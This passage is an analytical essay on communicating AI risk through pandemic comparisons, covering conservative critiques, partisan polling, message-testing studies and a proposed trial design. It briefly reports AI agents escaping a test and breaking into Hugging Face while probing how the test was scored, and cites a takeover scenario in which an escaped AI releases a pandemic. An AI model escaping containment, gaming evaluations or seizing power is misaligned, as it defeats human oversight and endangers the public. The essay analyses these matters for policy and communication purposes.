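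Besides the sewage tests and ready-made vaccine designs, he wants prediction markets, a trust fund for pandemics, temporary partnerships like the one that sped up the US COVID-19 vaccines, and advance plans for trials that deliberately infect volunteers. He chose these measures because they don't depend on wise politicians. Politicians can ignore a report more easily than an existing fund or a public alarm.

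There is good evidence that faster vaccines would save lives. Sharma and colleagues cite a model in which having a vaccine within 100 days prevented 99% of the 38 million deaths a pandemic would otherwise have caused. But Tabarrok is too optimistic when he says that the technologies he proposes are cheap and need little continued attention. A library of vaccine designs is only useful if factories can make the doses, and supply was the main bottleneck for most of 2021. By one estimate, enough capacity for the world would cost about $60 billion to build and $5 billion a year to maintain. That might well be worthwhile, but it is the kind of spending governments cut when there is no pandemic.

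The main objection is that vaccines protect people from only one route to catastrophe. They would do nothing about a cyberattack on power grids or a gradual loss of control to AI systems. How much this matters depends on how much of the danger comes through biology:

share of AI risk removed = share that comes through pathogens × share of those cases that preparation prevents

If half of AI catastrophe risk came from engineered diseases and preparation stopped a third of them, the total risk would fall by a sixth. If only a tenth of the risk came from engineered diseases, the same preparation would reduce the total by a thirtieth. Nobody knows the true share, though most of the AI leaders Axios questioned named a killer pathogen as their greatest fear.

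Better defences against disease may also help against an AI system that has escaped human control. In a scenario by Wasil and colleagues, such a system releases a pandemic to weaken governments before it takes over. Better defences would remove one of its weapons, though it could still choose another. Pandemic preparation is therefore part of AI safety, and it is worth paying for even if the fears about AI prove wrong, because natural pandemics will come anyway.

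## Speaking to people divided by COVID-19

Some Americans remember the pandemic for officials who acted too late and neighbours who ignored the danger, while others remember it for closed schools, ruined businesses and experts who sounded far more certain than they were. A speaker who compares AI to COVID-19 brings back all of these memories, and people use them to argue both for and against AI rules.

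### AI alarm as another COVID panic

Public alarm about AI rose sharply after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. By the end of the month, at least three commentators had compared the alarm to what they saw as the panic of 2020.

In The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026), veteran conservative campaigner Gary Bauer accepts that COVID-19 was a serious disease and that AI has real dangers, but he objects to how politicians use such dangers. He says Democratic governors used the virus as an excuse to shut down the economy just as Donald Trump was beginning his re-election campaign. He writes that Democrats are now campaigning against data centres, a few months before the midterm elections and with share prices at record highs, while one 27-year-old's posts have frightened the whole country. Bauer adds that China will catch up if the United States abruptly slows AI development,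 since experts put China only six to nine months behind.

He has a good general point, because a danger can be real and the response to it still dishonest or excessive. But he also claims that the virus came from a Chinese laboratory, perhaps intentionally, and that Democrats changed election laws to make cheating easier. Nobody has established where the virus came from, and courts and recounts found no fraud large enough to have changed the 2020 result. Republican governors closed businesses too, and the first national social distancing guidelines came from Trump's White House.

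*The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID* (Strom, 2026) argues that the AI panic copies earlier ones and leads to control and regulation that benefit elites instead of the public. Whether AI rules would do this depends on who writes them. A costly licence might protect the largest companies from competitors, but a duty to report accidents would fall mainly on those companies.

In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026), subheaded "Rushed regulation is bad regulation", Michael Lind argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI. He thinks people who want one comprehensive AI law mistakenly treat AI as a single technology, whereas he sees it as a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, national security and other fields. He is also sceptical of letting the industry regulate itself, since most examples of successful self-regulation come from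 industries such as video games, where the public has little to lose.

Lind emphasises that Trump and Lina Khan, the competition regulator under Joe Biden, both favour using existing law. But in the post he quotes, Khan also says that governments must pursue new efforts alongside enforcement, so she supports only half of his case. Existing law also works mostly after somebody has been harmed, and in the United States it may not require a company to report alarming behaviour in a test.

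### Bate on emergency powers

The most careful version of the COVID-19 argument comes from Roger Bate, writing for the Brownstone Institute, a group founded by critics of lockdowns. He used to assume that people would adapt to AI as they had adapted to railways and electricity. Bate, in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, explains that the pandemic changed his mind about institutions more than about technology. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

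1. When officials believe that the stakes are enormous, their institutions reward confidence and punish anyone who admits a mistake.
2. Officials who take extraordinary powers in the name of safety rarely give them back willingly.
3. Slowing or stopping advanced AI would take extraordinary powers over computing, research and information, and only governments and international bodies could hold them.
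4. People who fear AI must therefore rely on the institutions that, in his view, did worst in the pandemic.

Bate adds that private companies at least face lawsuits, competition and loss of reputation. A government that acts to prevent a catastrophe can describe its failures as necessary and keep the evidence secret. It can also justify almost anything by asking what would happen if a terrorist built the technology first. Bate wants people to examine calls for oversight as sceptically as they examine claims that nobody can stop the technology, though he does not deny that AI is dangerous.

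The second step fits COVID-19 less well than he suggests. Most US states lifted their stay-at-home orders within months, the federal emergency ended in May 2023, and legislators in more than half the states later limited health officials' powers. The surveillance powers that governments took after September 2001 are a better example. His faith in competition is also doubtful for AI, since the companies themselves say that competition stops them from slowing down.

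Shurk (2026) argues in *AI Is COVID 2.0* that emergencies are when the Bill of Rights matters, because free speech and the privacy of the home are easy to support in quiet times. The principle is sound, even though he calls COVID-19, which killed more than a million Americans, "a harsh flu".

Both writers treat AI oversight as one thing, but the measures people propose differ greatly in how much power they require.

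| Measure | Who has to obey | How much it resembles a lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting AI incidents | AI developers | Hardly at all |
| Outside tests before a model's release | AI developers | Hardly at all. It is closer to the approval of a medicine |
| Controls on advanced chips and data centres | Chip makers, cloud companies and their customers | Somewhat, because a central authority would decide who may use computing power |
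| Cutting off networks or electricity in an emergency | Everybody | A great deal |

Bate's argument is strongest against the bottom row. It gives hardly any reason to oppose the top row, which would reduce the secrecy he complains about. Legislators could partly address his objections to the other rows by writing an expiry date into any emergency power and letting courts review how officials use it.

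### Conservatives who want AI restrained

Other conservatives direct their distrust at the people building AI. Joe Borelli did this by comparing AI development to gain-of-function research, and Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, did it without mentioning COVID-19.

Miller spoke in September 2025 at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees and several speakers from the Trump administration. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than all of humanity, would more likely than not kill everyone. But he had noticed that audiences seem oddly unconcerned about extinction, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if people survived.

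He argued that superintelligent tutors would teach children the values of the companies that made them. If AI took every job, he said, husbands would no longer support their families, and everyone would depend on government payments funded by taxes that AI companies might one day stop paying. He also said young people would prefer artificial partners to real ones. He called superintelligence a false god and its developers "betrayers of our species", and asked for a worldwide shutdown backed by strict treaties. He told those who worry about China that the two countries are racing off a cliff, so each has a selfish reason to stop.

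The argument suits an audience that distrusts experts because they can accept it while trusting very few of them. Miller cited leading AI researchers, but he also pointed out that the heads of the AI companies themselves had warned of extinction. A listener who thinks those executives are reckless can still accept their warning as an admission about their own work.

But his remedy, a worldwide ban, would need the sort of governments and treaty bodies that Bate distrusts. Jeffrey Tucker, who founded the Brownstone Institute, was on the same panel as Miller, so the same audience may well include people with both sets of worries.

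Someone who read the talk asked whether Miller really shared his audience's fear of atheism and genetic engineering, and thought it a little manipulative if he didn't. Miller replied that he had been an atheist for several decades and now considered himself agnostic, and that he had no objection to modest genetic selection. He did oppose contempt for religious people and for humanity as it is. A speaker who appeals to an audience's values should be ready to answer the same question honestly.

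### What people carry over from the pandemic

These arguments draw on three separate attitudes, which affect support for AI rules in different ways.

| Attitude from COVID-19 | What it suggests about AI | Effect on support for AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of experts | AI researchers may be exaggerating too | Weakens it |
| Fear of emergency powers | Governments may use AI as a reason to take control and keep it | Weakens it |
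| Suspicion of secretive laboratories | AI companies also do risky work in private and judge their own safety | Can strengthen it |

The case for worrying about an AI catastrophe depends heavily on expert judgement, so distrust of experts is very damaging. That distrust has a basis. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, transcribed in Rev's *Fauci Congressional Hearing*, Senator Ashley Moody reminded Anthony Fauci that he had told television viewers in March 2020 that there was no reason to walk around in a mask. He later explained that the critical issue had been saving scarce masks for the people who needed them. In 2024 he told Congress that he knew of no studies behind the six-foot distancing rule.

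But someone who consistently distrusts experts would doubt reassurances about AI as much as warnings. The mask advice was wrongly reassuring, at least as the public heard it. The people who say that AI is under control are experts too, and many of them own shares in AI companies. A speaker can also ask for less trust by citing events that outsiders can confirm, such as the break-in that Hugging Face itself reported.

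People who fear emergency powers may agree that AI is dangerous and still reject the proposed remedy. Making AI sound more dangerous won't win them over and may well harden their opposition, because a greater emergency gives officials an excuse to claim greater powers. It helps more to say exactly what a proposed rule requires, whom it binds and when it ends.

Suspicion of laboratories can help the case for AI rules because the rules would restrict laboratories rather than the listener. Like Borelli's argument, this appeal works wherever COVID-19 came from. But people who distrust AI companies may also dismiss the companies' warnings as advertising. They might support strict rules but oppose any that the companies helped write.

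Many people hold all three attitudes at once. A speaker who says "lab leak" to make people think about careless scientists will also remind some listeners of lockdowns. The speaker can avoid this by citing an older accident, such as Pirbright.

### The Fauci hearing

Rand Paul, the Republican senator who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, combined all three attitudes when he opened that hearing on 29 July 2026. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Rand Paul* (2026), he accused Fauci of presenting his advice as "the dictates of science itself", of making the lockdowns possible, and of funding dangerous research at a Wuhan laboratory and then hiding it. CIDRAP's *Fauci invokes Fifth Amendment during congressional hearing* notes that Fauci has said nobody can rule out a laboratory leak, though the evidence for one is still inconclusive.

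Fauci told the senators that Paul was obsessed with prosecuting him. He then declined to answer more than 100 questions, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Greene (2026), in *A Senate Panel Has Voted to Hold Fauci in Contempt of Congress*, reports that the committee voted along party lines on 6 August to advance a contempt resolution. Republicans argued that Biden's pardon had removed any need for Fauci to stay silent. Democrats called the hearing an attempt to trap him and said the committee should be preparing for the next outbreak.

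One Democrat, John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, broke slightly from the pattern by saying he regretted how he had treated the laboratory theory early in the pandemic. It had seemed to make sense to him, but it had become a right-wing idea, and he thought partisanship might have blinded him. His remarks suggest that some people outside Paul's party are open to an argument about careless laboratories.

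Several of Paul's complaints would apply to an AI company with few changes. He objected that Fauci described the benefits of risky research very broadly but defined its danger very narrowly. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has written that AI could "cure most major diseases", while the company writes its own definition of a dangerous model. Paul also complained that no American inspector had visited the Wuhan laboratory, and US law doesn't require government inspections of AI laboratories either.

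Nobody at the hearing made this connection or mentioned AI in nearly three hours, although OpenAI had admitted only eight days earlier that its models had broken out of a test. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that in September Paul was in a dispute with another Republican over a proposed off switch for AI, and that opponents blocked Senator John Kennedy's bill to create one. Someone can want outsiders to inspect a laboratory and still not want the government to have an off switch for AI, so suspicion of laboratories does not lead straight to support for AI rules. If it did, Paul would be an obvious person to lead the campaign for them.

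### Party, trust and AI in the polls

Republicans lost far more trust in scientists than Democrats did. Surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found that the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 85% in April 2020 to 66% in October 2024. Among Democrats it stayed at about nine in ten. If people transferred their distrust of health experts to AI experts, we would expect Republicans to worry much less about AI than Democrats do.

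*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) found almost no difference between the parties in general concern about AI. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, also found almost no difference when it asked about risks to society. The parties differ over whom they trust to deal with AI, as the table shows. Its last two rows come from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, a report on a survey of US adults.

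| Source | Date and sample | View | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Bishop | June 2025, 5,023 adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | 51% |
| Eom and colleagues | October 2025, 2,519 adults | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 47% | 49% |
| Anderson and Bishop | March 2025, 3,605 adults | Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 36% |
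| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 61% | 74% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 53% | 65% |

Democrats and Republicans have only recently become equally concerned about AI. In 2021, just 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, and Republicans were more worried. Democratic concern has risen steadily since then, while Republican concern has fallen nine points since 2023.

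Trust in regulators changed even faster. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, Democrats were the more distrustful party. The change of president in between is a likelier explanation than memories of lockdowns, which can't have reversed in two years. But most Republicans still doubt the government, so the fear Bate describes may be widespread even when their own party is in charge.

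Suspicion of AI companies is now more common among Democrats than among Republicans. In the Axios Harris Poll of corporate reputations, which Axios reported in May 2026, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from one point in 2024. Anthropic's gap was only one point. The company had quarrelled with the Trump administration earlier that year over the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. An argument about secretive laboratories may therefore appeal to many people on the left who have no interest in the Wuhan dispute, and listeners may react differently depending on which company the speaker names.

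The Wisconsin survey also comes close to testing whether distrust of science makes people dismiss AI risk. Eom and colleagues sorted respondents by how much authority they grant to science.

| View of AI | Low authority | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely risky for society | 53% | 44% | 48% |
| Mostly or extremely beneficial for society | 18% | 22% | 37% |
| Support research that involves AI | 50% | 59% | 75% |

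The people who trust science least were slightly more likely than anyone else to see AI as a serious risk, and much less likely to expect benefits. So distrust of science seems to go with wariness of AI itself, although a person can be wary of AI and still distrust the scientists who warn about it. Part of the difference over benefits arises because the researchers' scale counts a belief that science and technology help society. The question about risk didn't mention catastrophe, so people may have been thinking of lost jobs or fake videos.

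People who are equally worried about AI can also have different reasons. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey that asked about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada who would win and who would lose economically from AI. Their answers fell into four patterns of belief, which corresponded to political preferences. People who saw AI as a threat wanted the government to prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining. The researchers warn that politicians could easily exploit the division.

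### Whether hostility spills over

Finding out whether attitudes to COVID-19 shape attitudes to AI would require asking the same people about both. None of the polls above did this, so they can only show whether the two follow the same party lines. The closest evidence comes from arguments about climate change and vaccines.

Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2025), in *Incivility in Public Health Policy Discussions Spills Over to Public Engagement*, collected 38.4 million tweets about climate change from February 2019 to August 2021, and 2.1 million Reddit comments. They used software to estimate how likely each post was to be rude enough to drive people away. In the first three months of the pandemic, climate tweets that mentioned COVID-19 were no ruder than the rest. From June 2020 they became much ruder, and tweets that mentioned Fauci were ruder still. This was true of both supporters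 and opponents of climate policy.

The difference remained when the researchers compared tweets from the same account, so rude people mentioning COVID-19 more often doesn't fully explain it. The researchers can't tell whether the subject made people angry or angry people used it as an insult. In either case, a speaker who brings up COVID-19 in a public argument about AI should expect some of the same hostility.

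Kristin Lunz Trujillo and colleagues, who surveyed American adults during the pandemic, similarly found that views of the COVID-19 vaccine affected how people felt about flu shots and vaccines in general. People on the right and the unvaccinated became more hostile to vaccines, while people on the left and those who had received at least two doses became more favourable.

AI may be less vulnerable to hostility over COVID-19 than flu shots or climate change. A flu shot is similar to a COVID-19 vaccine, and climate change had divided the American parties long before 2020. Narimanzadeh and colleagues found that the hostility followed an existing division, in particular a populist dislike of international organisations. On that evidence, a proposal for a world AI agency is more likely to revive the arguments of 2020 than a proposal for American companies to report their accidents. But COVID-19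 went from a shared worry to a partisan one in about three months, so AI can't be counted on to stay out of party politics.

### The November midterms

Bauer wrote in The Patriot Post that if people spreading panic could crash the economy before election day, Democrats could win by huge margins. Democrats won both houses of Congress comfortably on 3 November, but this does little to support his explanation, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

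Events after the election are a better test of his suspicion about timing. If the alarm had been meant to influence the election, it should have faded afterwards, but Anthropic paused the release of new advanced models almost four weeks after the vote. The opposing argument also continued after the election, with Shurk publishing his essay on 22 November.

We can't tell from the result whether memories of COVID-19 changed anyone's mind about AI. Voters were choosing between candidates with views on many subjects, and a person who voted against a lockdown-era governor may not have been thinking about AI.

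### Outside the United States

In the United States, the right tends to resent the COVID-19 restrictions and the left tends to defend them, but the party divide is less clear in Britain. A Conservative government imposed the lockdowns there, the Labour opposition largely supported them, and much of the loudest resistance came from Conservative members of parliament. Rishi Sunak, also a Conservative, quoted the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk while he was prime minister. A speaker in Britain can't guess someone's view of lockdowns, or of AI, from the party they vote for.

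In Sweden, the argument about experts was nearly the reverse. The public health agency advised against a general lockdown, and a centre-left government mostly followed that advice. Many of the Swedes who attacked the official experts wanted more restrictions. They might see the lesson that experts can be wrong as a reason to take more precautions with AI.

Honigsbaum (2026), a British historian of pandemics with no stake in the fight over Fauci, writes in *Regulate or die!* that warnings about superintelligence echo the concerns about gain-of-function experiments. He then asks whether the prophecies of doom are overblown.

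Foreign examples can divide Americans as well. Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Democrats but a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively. A speaker who cites European AI law as a model will reassure many Democrats but give many Republicans another reason to object.

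## Testing a pandemic comparison on an audience

A speaker who compares AI to a pandemic usually hopes to help the public grasp AI risk. "Grasp" could mean any of three things:

- Understanding is whether people can say correctly what might go wrong, how it would happen and what would stop it.
- Concern is how likely and how serious they think the danger is.
- Support is whether they favour a particular policy.

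A comparison can raise concern and support while lowering understanding. Someone who hears that an AI worm spreads like a virus may worry more and support quarantining infected computers, but may also wrongly expect the outbreak to fade as computers become immune.

People who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it, though they can also be more concerned about certain risks, according to GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*. An audience can become worried or confident without learning anything. After Nate Soares's talk at Harvard, people who had known little about the subject became more confident in their estimates of the risk, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares didn't test what anyone had understood, so it's unclear whether that confidence was justified.

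Researchers can test whether people know a fact separately from whether they know a metaphor for it. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026), 65.6% of respondents knew that AI can give a wrong answer even when asked for a fact, but only 46.6% had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate". Some respondents evidently knew the fact without knowing the metaphor.

### The Engagious dial tests

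In a dial test, people listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about it from moment to moment. The research firm Engagious ran two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how the script changed between rounds.

In July, the script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, the script described the Hugging Face incident instead. Most respondents had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Fears they had dismissed as conjecture now seemed plausible to them. Engagious concluded that an audience needs a real example before it will take catastrophic risk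 seriously.

In the July round, respondents favoured all six policies in the script, including incident reporting and an off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who only wants those policies may therefore not need a frightening comparison.

The tests are weak evidence about why the second script did better. Engagious gives no group sizes or scores and had no control group. In the second script, it also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an open admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped.

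Engagious reports that the August respondents brought up the films *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and *Mission: Impossible*, and episodes of *Star Trek*. It suspects that the script's mention of Hollywood encouraged these references. Its report doesn't mention anyone bringing up a pandemic, though some respondents may have thought of one.

The films are a reason to doubt that the horrified respondents understood the incident. The machines in *Terminator* set out to exterminate humanity, whereas OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to find out how a test was scored. Someone who left the session picturing the film would have become more concerned but less well informed, and a dial can't distinguish that from informed concern. People also draw policy views from films. A 62-year-old woman in Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* opposed using AI in war because in Hollywood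 movies "it never ends well".

*UK Compass*, which draws on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, dial-tested five messages on a scale from 0 to 100. The message about runaway AI scored lowest, at 66.1. One focus group participant called such talk "scaremongering" and compared it to the fuss about computers before the year 2000. Another thought people could just pull the plug.

The British results also depended on when the researchers asked. Most groups rated the runaway-AI message higher once they had time to think. A message about innovation and growth did well while people were listening, but several groups liked it less afterward. A striking comparison could easily follow the second pattern, so a test needs to measure reactions both immediately and after people have had time to think.

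### Tests of themes and tone

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to judge 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about extinction ranked lowest.

This method ranks messages against each other, so a message can finish last and still persuade people. Each theme's score also depends on only a few sentences. One unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, which would otherwise have scored about zero, the midpoint. Extinction did badly in nearly every demographic group, but the test doesn't show whether describing it differently, such as by comparing it to a pandemic, would have done better or worse.

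A British trial that measured willingness to act reached a similar result. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a technology entrepreneur, reports that Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms. Environmental harm scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58 and extinction 14. Job losses are often the first AI harm people mention in surveys, so the harm that worries people most may not be the one that gets them to act.

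An experiment on tone found that concern and support differed. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One group read a fearful article about catastrophic AI risk, one read a hopeful article, one read an article that mixed the two tones, and a control group read none of them.

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk | The fearful article raised it most. The share giving the highest possible rating was 9%, against 2% in the control group |
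| Support for a federal AI regulator | All three articles raised it. The hopeful one had the highest average, but the differences between the articles could be chance |
| Support for a six-month pause | The fearful article raised it most |

Readers found the fearful article less credible than the others. The hopeful article may have won support for regulation because it persuaded people that regulation would work. If the same holds for pandemic comparisons, a speaker who wants support for a rule might do better to mention a measure that worked against disease than to dwell on the death toll.

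Johanna cautions that these results come from testing too many things without firm hypotheses. A reader of the post also pointed out that there was only one article for each tone, so something other than tone could explain an article's effect. The question about regulation compared the proposed agency to the one that approves medicines. Every group saw that comparison, so the experiment can't show what effect it had.

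The findings conflict on whether an example has to be real. In the research behind *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, the most compelling story was an invented one about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It did better than stories taken from the news, contrary to Engagious's conclusion. Based on this result, the post recommends analogies that are easy to imagine, but the research didn't test that advice.

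### Why none of this settles the question

Nobody appears to have published a trial that isolates the effect of comparing AI to a pandemic, gain-of-function research or a lab leak. The tests above changed the theme, the tone or several things at once.

The study closest in design to a test of the pandemic comparison is about anthropomorphic language. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans one of two versions of a seven- or eight-page text about AI. Both versions gave the same facts, but one used human terms, such as "how they think", and the other avoided them. The choice of words made little or no difference to people's views on most questions.

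A separate group of 97 people read articles about severe risks from AI, including one that likened its power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they saw AI's effect on society less favourably and had less faith in safety testing, but the results were inconclusive on whether their views about humans losing control of AI had changed. Hou and colleagues think the substance of a text may matter more than its style. A pandemic comparison involves both, since "lab leak" is a choice of words that also implies a claim about what happened. We therefore can't tell from their result whether such a comparison would change readers' views.

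*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people who read about crime as a "virus" infecting a city preferred rehabilitation, while those who read about it as a "beast" leaned towards punishment. But Gerard Steen and colleagues found no such effect in a 2014 follow-up that added a version with neither metaphor. Researchers need a version like this to tell whether a metaphor has any effect.

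### A trial that would isolate the comparison

The missing trial would randomly assign people to read one of two accounts of the Hugging Face incident and why it worries people. The accounts would be identical except that one would include a few sentences calling the incident a lab leak, and the other would have neutral sentences of the same length in their place. A third group could read a version comparing the incident to an accident at a chemical plant, which would show whether any effect comes from the lab leak comparison in particular.

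Afterwards everyone would mark statements like these true or false.

| Statement | Answer | Wrong inference it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's computers began producing new copies of the models, which attacked other companies | False | An escape starts an epidemic |
| OpenAI could switch off the models that broke in | True | Nobody can recall what has escaped |
| The models got out without looking for a way past their barriers | False | A leak is passive |
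| The incident was dangerous because the models were designing a germ | False | AI risk means an AI-made pandemic |
| Scientists have established that COVID-19 came from a laboratory | False | The phrase "lab leak" settles the dispute |

Both texts should contain the answers to the first four statements, so that a difference between the groups would come from the comparison and not from missing facts. The statement about COVID-19 has to come last, or it will remind the plain group of the pandemic before they answer the others. The list also needs questions that a good comparison ought to help with, so that the trial can detect benefits as well as harms. One example is whether a very rare failure becomes likely after thousands of tests.

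Hou and colleagues discarded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right. That made sense for studying careful readers, but a test of the pandemic comparison is meant to measure wrong answers. Discarding people can also make the groups less alike. Of the 200 people who started each version of the text on chatbots, Hou and colleagues dropped 25 from one version and 38 from the other.

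The researchers would need to record attitudes to COVID-19 before participants read the lab-leak text, because the text might change their answers. They could ask whether people trust health officials, whether the restrictions went too far and where they think the virus came from. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) describes a precedent, a British trial that recorded beliefs about COVID-19 and three other subjects before participants did any research. But in a trial of a pandemic comparison, asking about COVID-19 minutes before participants read the text would remind both groups of the pandemic. Asking a week or two earlier, in a survey that covers several other subjects, would reduce this problem.

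The test should rate concern separately and measure support with a question about one specific policy, worded identically for everyone because wording can strongly affect the answers. The 2023 extinction statement is unsuitable because it mentions pandemics, so it would expose the group meant to see no comparison to one. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely US voters, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings. One wording likened the review of AI models to the review of new drugs and got 68%, while a question about a formal review without that comparison got 65%. The two questions also used different formats, so the gap is not reliable evidence of the comparison's effect.

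The researchers should ask all the questions again a week or two later. If the lab-leak group is still more worried but has forgotten what happened, the comparison has alarmed them without explaining the risk.

### How many people the trial needs

Support for national-security testing of the most capable models, the lowest of the AI Policy Institute's eight figures for federal oversight, makes a reasonable starting point. Suppose 59% of the plain group support it and the comparison raises this to 64%. The number of people needed in each group is

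n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that if the comparison did nothing, the trial would wrongly report an effect one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the trial would detect a real five-point rise four times in five. With these figures,

n = 7.85 × (0.59 × 0.41 + 0.64 × 0.36) / 0.05² ≈ 1,480

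or nearly 3,000 people for two groups. The number depends mostly on the size of the effect, because the formula divides by its square.

| Rise in support | People per group |
|---|---|
| 59% to 61% | About 9,410 |
| 59% to 64% | About 1,480 |
| 59% to 69% | About 360 |

Johanna's groups had about 300 people each. On a yes-or-no question, groups of that size can reliably detect only a rise of about 11 percentage points or more, which is a lot to expect from a few sentences. A trial that small could easily miss a useful effect, and the researchers might then report that the comparison makes no difference.

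Weighting the answers to match the population would increase the required sample size further. The AI Policy Institute's weighted sample of 1,007 people has a margin of error of 4.2 points, about the same as a simple random sample of 540.

Many people will want to know whether the comparison works on Democrats but puts off Republicans, and finding out takes a much larger trial. Suppose it raises support by five points among Democrats and not at all among Republicans. To detect that difference, the researchers have to estimate the effect in each party and subtract one from the other. Each estimate uses only half the sample, and the subtraction combines the errors of both. They would need about 3,000 people in each of four groups (two parties, two texts), or 12,000 in total, four times as many as before.

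Differences between parties are often smaller than that. If the comparison raised support by 6.25 points in one party and 3.75 in the other, detecting the 2.5-point gap would take about 47,000 people, 16 times as many as the basic trial. These totals exclude independents. The AI Policy Institute's poll included about 339 Republicans. If they were split between two texts, the poll could detect only a rise of at least 14 points or so. Claims that a small trial has found a message that works on only one party therefore deserve suspicion, especially if the researchers checked many subgroups and reported the one that stood out.

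Testing whether a pandemic comparison affects people who resented the COVID-19 restrictions differently from people who supported them also means comparing two effects, so the same arithmetic applies. A research team that can afford to survey only 3,000 people should choose one such question in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

A speaker with no research budget can still catch the worst misunderstandings by trying the comparison on ten people from the intended audience and asking each to explain what might happen next and what would stop it. If 20% of the audience would draw a particular wrong conclusion, the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Ten people are too few to measure whether the comparison raises support by five points, but their answers can reveal a sentence that needs rewriting.
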